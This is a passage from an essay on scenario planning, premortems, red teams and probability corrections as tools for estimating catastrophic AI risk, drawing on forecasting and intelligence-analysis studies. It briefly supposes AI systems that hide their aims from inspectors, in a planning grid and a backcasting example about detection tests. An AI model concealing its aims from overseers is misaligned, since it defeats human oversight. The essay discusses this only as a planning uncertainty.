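The third rule exists because a middle case looks like a sensible compromise, whatever it contains. In a 1987 experiment, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios to help them forecast sales. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. If a set of AI scenarios offered utopia, extinction and muddling through, readers would be inclined to expect muddling through just because it is in the middle.

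The ban on probabilities has a more philosophical basis. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can legitimately assign probabilities only when they can list every possibility, as with the faces of a die. Scenario planners can't do this for the questions they work on. This argument is close to Grossi's objection to estimating a catch-all and has the same weakness, since an incomplete list can still give an upper or lower bound.

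Banning probabilities may also do less than planners hope. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) ran a simulated planning exercise that asked some people for "probable" values for extreme outcomes, others for "plausible" values and others for "surprising" ones. The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, so people told to consider what is plausible may still be thinking about what is likely.

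McKinsey's *The Dos and Don'ts of Scenario Planning* warns managers against assuming that the future will look like the past, but also against giving too much weight to unlikely events. To follow the second piece of advice, they need some idea of how unlikely the events are.

### Four futures from two uncertainties

The best-known way to build a set of scenarios is the *two-axis method*. Planners start with a decision and list the social, technological, economic and political forces that could affect it. They set aside the forces whose effects they can foresee, then choose the two most important uncertainties that remain. Each uncertainty has two extremes, so combining them gives four futures.

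Suppose a government is deciding how far to let AI run essential services, such as hospitals and the electricity grid, by 2035. Its planners choose two uncertainties. One is whether inspectors will be able to tell what an AI system is really trying to do. The other is whether a few companies or many will be able to build the most capable systems.

| | A few companies build the best AI | Many companies build the best AI |
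|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors can tell what an AI is trying to do** | Services improve, but the government depends on two or three suppliers, whose owners gain political power | Trustworthy AI is cheap and common, but criminals also have capable systems that obey them |
| **Inspectors cannot tell** | One hidden fault could affect every service at once, but the few companies could agree to stop | Nobody can make every company stop, but systems from different companies might expose one another's faults |

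Each of the four futures contains a danger and an advantage, so none is an obvious favourite. The planners can now test policies against all four. Keeping enough trained staff to run a hospital by hand would help in every one. Licensing the companies that build the best AI would be fairly easy in the left-hand column and much harder in the right-hand one. The government can learn this without knowing which future is most likely.

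The set is still selective. Planners who start with eight important uncertainties can choose 28 different pairs, and each pair produces different futures. The pair above leaves out a war between major powers and assumes AI will be able to run a hospital by 2035.

The grid could also distort an estimate of risk. A planner who believes that the bottom right-hand future has a 5% chance sees it take up a quarter of the page. If the planner's answer drifts a fifth of the way towards an equal share, it becomes

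(0.2 × 25%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 9%

which is almost twice what the planner believes. Refusing to write down a probability hides this error but may not prevent it.

### Working back from a good future

In *backcasting*, planners describe a future they want and work back to the present, asking at each step what would have to happen first. A premortem instead starts from an assumed failure. Energy researchers developed backcasting in the 1970s and 1980s, when forecasts based on past trends were of little help to people who wanted to change those trends.

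The same government might describe a good 2035 in which AI runs the grid and the hospitals, and staff can safely switch off any system that misbehaves. Working back from there could give these steps:

1. By 2033, every hospital and power company has practised running for a week without AI.
2. By 2031, inspectors have a test that reveals whether an AI is hiding its aims, because the government won't license AI for these services without one.
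3. By 2029, AI companies give inspectors full access to their most capable systems, so that researchers can develop the test.
4. By 2027, the government passes a law requiring that access and starts to pay for the research.

The second step is the weakest, because nobody knows whether researchers can produce such a test by 2031, or at all. A writer working forward could easily pass over this uncertainty by having researchers "make progress" each year. Working backward shows what the researchers must achieve and by when, and the planners can then ask what the government should do if the researchers fail.

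Backcasting corrects for the difficulty of writing success stories by requiring planners to write one. But the result, like *Plan A*, is only one route to success, so it can show what success would require but not how likely it is.

### Using one bias against another

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who worked with Shell, suggested in *Multiple scenario development* (1993) that scenarios could improve judgment by using one bias to counteract another. People are usually overconfident, so they give extreme outcomes too little probability. The conjunction error, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with forecasters in Istanbul, makes a detailed story seem too likely. A detailed story about an extreme outcome could therefore raise a manager's estimate of its probability towards the right level.

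This works only if the manager's estimate was too low. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a manager gives it 2%. If a vivid story adds 6 percentage points, the new estimate is 8%, which is much closer. But if the true chance was 2%, the story has made a correct estimate four times too high. A story about AI failure could likewise improve the estimate of someone who has never taken AI risk seriously but make an accurate estimate worse. The error can be large, as it was for Tetlock's experts on Canada, whose combined probabilities rose to 158% when they should have totaled 100%.

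Schoemaker ran four experiments, two on how scenarios affected people's confidence and two on whether their beliefs were coherent. In the confidence experiments, MBA students estimated ranges for quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, as they should if scenarios reduce overconfidence. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that there was no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges just because they were answering a second time.

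Schoemaker also found that the effect could reverse. In a note to his 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Scenario Planning*, he reports that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe the reasons. A far-fetched AI story could likewise make a reader more confident that nothing like it will happen.

In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek did use a control group. They asked psychology students to forecast things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts. The two studies measured confidence differently and used different students, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to expect scenarios to reliably make people less confident.

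The 1993 experiments also did not test whether the conjunction error caused the wider ranges. In a 2023 reply to critics, also titled *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed with Schoemaker that this explanation was a theoretical suggestion. They had run a controlled experiment on it, and the results were then under review, but they stressed that no single experiment could settle the matter.

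### What happened when experts used scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in three workshops at American transport agencies. The experts included company executives and government planners, and the agencies used their advice on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The researchers had built four scenarios with the two-axis method. They randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, within groups that represented different kinds of organisation.

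The experts first judged the investments without any scenario. They then read their scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group, and judged the investments again. After lunch they learned about the other scenarios and gave their final judgments.

The scenarios changed the experts' opinions but not their overall confidence in them. In the second workshop, 69% of judgments changed between the first questionnaire and the last, while average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The first workshop also showed no significant overall change in confidence.

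Experts who considered a single scenario tended to shift their opinions to suit it. When a project was useful in their scenario, 63% of changes in opinion were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. When a project was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of changes were against it. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because the experts' own votes in the workshop determined which projects counted as useful. Still, they suggest that experts lean towards policies that suit their scenario even when they know it is one of several.

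Experts who were already certain changed their judgments about half as often as the others. So scenarios may have the least influence on the people whose overconfidence they are supposed to reduce.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies for 13 kinds of transport investment. They chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time before the exercise and 50% of the time after seeing several scenarios. This is the study's best evidence for scenario planning, since flexible plans are valuable when nobody knows what will happen. However, none of the workshops had a control group or tested whether the experts' judgments became more accurate.

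### When a balanced pair makes forecasts worse

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) is mainly about accuracy. The researchers gave 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product, estimated the chance that their forecast was within 5% of actual demand, and decided how many units to make. Some saw only the graphs. The others also read two scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic, in either mild or strong language.

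The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| What students received | Average forecasting error (units) | Expected total sales from their decisions (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and a mild pair of scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and a strong pair of scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

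Scenarios increased the average error by about 40% and did not reduce overconfidence. In all three groups, the students' answers implied that demand varied far less than it did. Yet the students who had read scenarios gave them an average of more than 4 out of 5 for usefulness.

The optimistic and pessimistic stories did not cancel out because students seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest week's sales. For example, one phone's sales had just fallen to 99 units. Its optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews, and its pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier. The fall was random, but the dispute seemed to explain it. Students already gave the latest week too much weight, and a story that matched it made them give it even more.

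The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because the stories contained no information about the next week's demand. Paying attention to them could only make the students' forecasts worse, whereas a good AI scenario may tell readers something true. Still, the result suggests that printing a success story beside a failure story may not balance it. After a month of alarming AI incidents, readers may believe the failure story and dismiss the success story, and after a quiet year they may do the opposite.

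### Scenario training against probability training

The best evidence on whether people can learn to imagine futures without spoiling their forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues ran an experiment among volunteers in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, one of the five competing teams. Probability training improved forecasts more than scenario training did, but the results also depended on when people made their forecasts and whether they worked in teams. In this table, lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

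| Training | Alone, first week of a question | Alone, middle two weeks | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, middle two weeks | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when people had little news and may have overlooked some possibilities. By the middle weeks its advantage had disappeared, and in the last week teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than teams with none. Probability training did at least as well as scenario training in every column. Mellers and colleagues kept only probability training for the tournament's second year.

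Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournament for four years and found that probability training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Starting with past frequency is easy for a question about an election or a missile test but very hard for extinction caused by AI, which has no past cases. So the training with the better record would also be harder for AI forecasters to use.

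These results are more encouraging than those from the demand experiment, possibly because the volunteers learned to come up with possible futures themselves and were warned about the mistakes this can cause, while the students forecasting demand were only given two stories.

### Recent scenarios for AI

AI scenario sets from 2025 and 2026 follow some of scenario planning's rules better than others. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios it considered plausible, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The set avoids a best, worst and middle case, but its scenarios differ in what AI can do, so none is in itself a success or a failure. Rapid progress, for example, could lead to either. A government could use the scenarios to plan for different speeds of progress, but to learn much about catastrophe it would need to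 add a second uncertainty, such as whether alignment works.

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios include a mild future that many lists of AI stories omit, in which investors lose interest in ever-larger AI projects, but none shows people handling very powerful AI well. In one of AI 2027's two endings, people keep control. However, the endings share everything up to October 2027, so they contrast much less than the scenarios in a two-axis set would. AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending, so readers have to look elsewhere for its authors' personal estimates.

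*Plan A* comes closest to backcasting because it starts from a good outcome and works out what governments would have to do to reach it. It is a proposal, so it needs no probability. But a reader who sets it beside AI 2027 has one future its authors recommend and another they fear, the kind of pair that misled Goodwin's students.

The Forecasting Research Institute attaches numbers to its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Its experts predicted how the panel will vote in 2030, and their average predictions were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The moderate scenario may have received the largest share because it is the most likely, or because it is in the middle. The institute could test this by giving some experts four scenarios, so that none is in the middle.

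An official requirement to write scenarios wouldn't guarantee that they cover a fair range of futures. Australia requires large companies to report on how they would fare in different climate futures. A study of 24 of them, which Chermack and colleagues also summarise, found that many treated this as a "box-ticking" exercise and gave few details of their assumptions, which left them room to pick favourable futures. AI companies under a similar rule would also have an incentive to pick favourable futures, while an organisation that campaigns against AI would have an incentive to pick unfavourable ones.

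Anyone who uses such scenarios to estimate P(doom) can follow a precaution from the transport workshops and write down an estimate before reading the scenarios. If their estimate is higher afterwards, they can look for the fact or argument that justifies the increase. If they find only a memorable story, they have good reason to return to their first estimate.

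## How red teams and intelligence analysts test one-sided judgements

People who write down an estimate before reading a scenario can later check whether it changed, but not whether it was already one-sided. One way to test for that is to give the estimate to a *red team*, a group assigned to attack a plan or judgment from the point of view of an opponent or critic.

Most exercises of this kind were designed to correct for planners who were too optimistic, or for *groupthink*, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves, so they deliberately look for ways a plan could fail. That suits a company about to launch a product it loves, but it is much less suitable for people who already imagine AI catastrophes for a living, because they may be too pessimistic.

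### Assuming the plan has failed

The best-known exercise is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a team has heard the plan, its leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

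Klein mainly wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. In one session, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that a military planning program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The programmers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misreported this result when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

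Barak asked his readers to assume that AGI had gone badly and explain how, so they probably thought of more causes than if he had asked whether it might go badly. If support theory is right, a longer list of causes can raise a person's estimate of the risk even when the extra causes are weak. Answers that assume a catastrophe, like those in the 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, don't show how likely one is.

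Premortems make people less confident. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

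*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared the effects of imagining failure and imagining success. In the experiment, 53 students judged a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Some first imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Students who imagined failure were less confident in the plan than those who did the unrelated task, but imagining success made no detectable difference. If stories about AI work the same way, a story of failure will change readers' judgements more than a story of success will. But this was a small experiment about changing passwords, and students who already expected the plan to work had little room to become more confident.

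The best evidence that premortems find real dangers comes from a 2016 study that Collins also describes. Dan Gallop and colleagues gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams that did a premortem found more risks than teams that brainstormed in the usual way, counting only risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

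None of these studies shows that a premortem makes people's probability estimates more accurate. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) came closer to testing this, with four experiments on 2,345 people. Two of the experiments were about predicting sports results. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed their imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to act on them, for example by researching the question or changing their prediction. Gandhi reports no improvement in accuracy.

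Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident, just as Schoemaker's vivid stories help only managers whose estimates are too low. A premortem would probably help at an AI company where everyone thinks a disaster is nearly impossible, but it might make estimates worse among researchers who already put the risk at 50%.

Government officials have other reasons to be careful with premortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants can use them to weaken a strategy, or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They also worried about leaks, so they ran their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This lets people speak freely, but it also prevents anyone from checking later which of the feared failures happened.

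Klein now teaches some less one-sided versions of the premortem. ShadowBox Training's course *The Power of Pre-mortems* includes a "Success Scan" for planning towards a goal and a "Double-Barreled" premortem that compares the risks of acting with those of doing nothing. The second could be useful for AI policy, because both pausing and racing can end badly.

### Team B

Red teams can go wrong when the people who set them up already want a particular answer. The standard example is from 1976, when outsiders re-examined American intelligence about the Soviet Union.

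A board of outside advisers to President Ford believed that the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint official judgments, had been underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. In 1975 it proposed that a rival group analyse the same evidence. William Colby, then director of the CIA, resisted the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the experiment was a concession to the right of Ford's party, which was challenging him strongly in an election year.

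Of the three outside teams, one studied Soviet air defences, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategy and objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, which people usually call Team B. Its members included General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense. The team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority and that the CIA had missed this by concentrating on hardware.

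The fullest review of the procedure is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought it legitimate to have outsiders criticise the estimates. But members of the board that had complained about the estimates helped choose the critics, and Pipes's team represented only one segment of opinion. The committee concluded that this had "predetermined" the outcome. It found the two technical teams much more useful, because they and the agencies' analysts learned from each other. It did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union.

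Some of Team B's claims later proved wrong. The historian Anne Hessing Cahn found that it had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, Team B ignored signs that Soviet military production was beginning to stagnate. The board had asked for an upward correction to the official estimates, but those were too high as well. A CIA review in 1989 found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

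Team B's defenders answer that these details miss the point. Pipes, who led the team, wrote in *Team B* (1986) that it was studying Soviet intentions rather than Soviet strength, and that almost nobody had asked whether its main conclusion was true. Critics had instead attacked the team's motives, which he compared to accusing a doctor of ill will for diagnosing a fatal disease. Derek Leebaert, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Team B*, concedes that the team made mistakes but says Russian sources have since shown it was right on all the key issues. Another defence, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Team B Strategic Initiatives Panel*, is that the CIA approved every member.

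Pipes is right that a bad motive doesn't make a claim false, and the team's arguments have to be judged on their merits. But the way its members were chosen affects how much anyone should learn from their alarm alone. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a threat is worse than the official estimate. They appoint a panel that would report a worse threat 95% of the time if it existed and 90% of the time if it didn't. If the panel reports one, the officials should raise their probability only to 31%. If they had appointed a more varied panel that would report a worse threat 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't, the same report should raise their probability to 63%.

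The same calculation applies to a company that asks well-known AI sceptics to review its safety case, and to a foundation that asks people who already fear AI to review its risk estimate.

Senator Gary Hart, in separate comments published with the committee's report, objected to another part of the exercise. He thought "worst case" analysis had real value, but that an intelligence director should supply both a catalogue of what an adversary *might* do and a judgment of what it probably *will* do. Readers can mistake the catalogue for the judgment, and a list of AI failure stories carries the same risk.

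### Explaining more than one outcome

Other methods can correct a judgment in either direction. The simplest is to *consider the opposite*. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. When asked to be fair and unbiased, both sides still became more convinced of their existing views. They did not when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

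In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them estimate the probability that they were right. People who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong gave better-calibrated probabilities. Writing down a reason why it might be right made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one.

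In three experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two, and then to judge how likely various outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome biased people towards it. Explaining a second outcome as well removed the bias, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first, but only if the second was plausible.

Someone who has just read AI 2027's "Race" ending could therefore try explaining how alignment might succeed, how AI progress might stall, or how companies might get by with imperfect fixes. But many people who worry about AI find every success story implausible, so the exercise may have no effect on them, even though they may need it most.

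Listing two or three plausible outcomes is probably safer than listing a dozen, because Tetlock's scenario exercises and the assertiveness experiments both suggest that asking for too many examples can backfire.

### Testing the analysts' method

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate technique for weighing several explanations, called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They score how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. They then add up only the negative scores and rate the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as most likely.

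Ignoring the positive scores should stop analysts from just collecting support for a favourite hypothesis, but it can give strange results. A hypothesis that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though the first has four strong pieces of evidence in its favour.

A US law passed in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like this one. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, ran one of the few proper experiments on whether they work, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had just been trained in the technique and had to use it. The other half could work however they liked, and got their training afterwards.

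The analysts had to estimate the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the local population. They also had twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and were told how common each characteristic was in every tribe. Mandel and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to calculate the right answers, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31% in the same order, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

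| Result | Used the technique | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Total given to "friendly" and "hostile" (should be 100%) | 95% | 98% |
| Average error in the probability of each tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of how useful each fact was and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

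The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The technique also did not help them rank the tribes correctly by likelihood. It made them much better at recognising which facts were useful, but they did not use this to make better probability estimates.

Both groups showed a strong unpacking effect. Their answers added up to almost exactly the possible total when there were two categories, friendly and hostile, but to more than one and a half times that total when there were four tribes. This happened even though the analysts gave the four numbers one after another on the same page.

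The experiment was artificial, since real analysts rarely get exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues replied that they saw no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a less clear one. That seems fair, but a test of 50 mostly junior analysts on one puzzle can't settle the question for every use of the method.

### Making the numbers add up

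Mandel and colleagues then tried correcting the analysts' answers. First they changed each person's four probabilities to the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst had said 20, 30, 40 and 30%, which add up to 120%, they would take 5 points off each answer to get 15, 25, 35 and 25%. This alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, which was 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people.

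Those figures are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored all the evidence and wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of only 13.5 points, because the right answers happened to be fairly close to 25%. Averaging makes extreme answers more moderate, which in this puzzle brought them closer to the right ones. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. However, the analysts did know something, because averaging more of their answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging more random numbers never did.

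Researchers can try the same correction on estimates of AI risk. Suppose three people judge four outcomes for this century, exactly one of which must happen. The outcomes are a catastrophe from loss of control, some other AI catastrophe, very powerful AI without a catastrophe, and neither powerful AI nor a catastrophe.

| Person | The four answers | Total | Risk as first stated | Risk after taking equal points off each answer | Risk after scaling every answer down |
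|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 15, 45, 40% | 120% | 35% | 25% | 29% |
| Second | 10, 6, 60, 44% | 120% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Third | 40, 20, 50, 30% | 140% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Average | | | 37% | 24% | 28% |

The "risk" columns add up the two kinds of catastrophe. The last column uses a simpler correction, which divides each answer by the person's total. Mandel and colleagues found that this worked slightly better in their experiment.

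Both corrections lower the average a lot, but they give very different risks for the second person, 6% and 13%. Taking equal points off every answer shrinks small probabilities by the largest proportion, and it takes more points in total off whichever side has more entries. Suppose someone gives four kinds of catastrophe 10% each and survival 80%, for a total of 120%. Taking 4 points off each answer leaves a risk of 24%, while scaling leaves 33%. So how a list is divided can distort the correction as well as the original estimate.

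Coherent numbers can also be completely wrong. If the first person had said 60, 30, 5 and 5%, the total would have been 100% and neither method would have changed anything. Averaging is also limited, because it removes only the errors that differ between people. If the true risk is 5% and everyone overstates it by 10 points because they have read the same frightening stories, the average of a thousand estimates is still 15%. Very small risks are even harder to estimate this way. When the true risk is 1%, nobody can underestimate it by more than one point, but many people can overestimate it by 20, and they will pull up the average.

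### Paying people to change an estimate

A few organisations have invited outsiders to challenge their estimates of AI risk. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its estimates and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them substantially. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070.

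| Prize | New estimate must be below | Or above |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 7% | 35% |
| $1.5 million | 3% | 75% |

The fund was willing to pay for arguments in either direction. In percentage points, the upper thresholds were much further from its original 15% than the lower ones. In odds, the two directions were nearly even for the smaller prize, which required dividing the original odds by about 2.3 or multiplying them by about 3. The larger prize required dividing them by almost 6 or multiplying them by 17, so it was easier to win by arguing for a lower risk. But an essay showing that 15% was about right could not have won either of these prizes, so people who set out to win them had a reason to look for dramatic arguments.

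Nobody found out whether it would have worked. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the prizes were never awarded.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with a similar question about catastrophe and another about when AGI would arrive. It judged essays by how much they informed the judges' thinking rather than how far they changed an estimate. The judges' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Six essays won a total of $225,000, and most of them gave reasons to expect less danger or a later arrival. Bates's essay, with its estimate of 1.6%, was one of the six winners.

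The contest result is some evidence that people who worry about AI will reward good arguments against their own view, but it doesn't show that the arguments changed their minds. The judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and that they sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy did not publish a revised probability with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the contest changed its estimate. The winners' optimism also isn't evidence that the risk is low. These judges already knew the case for worrying, so a fresh essay was more likely to argue against it.

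For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, and had them spend weeks examining one another's reasons. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group's estimate moved much towards the other's.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best of these questions to close the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point out of 20. By then each side had heard the other's strongest arguments at length, so it is hard to attribute the remaining 19 points to scenarios that one side had never considered.
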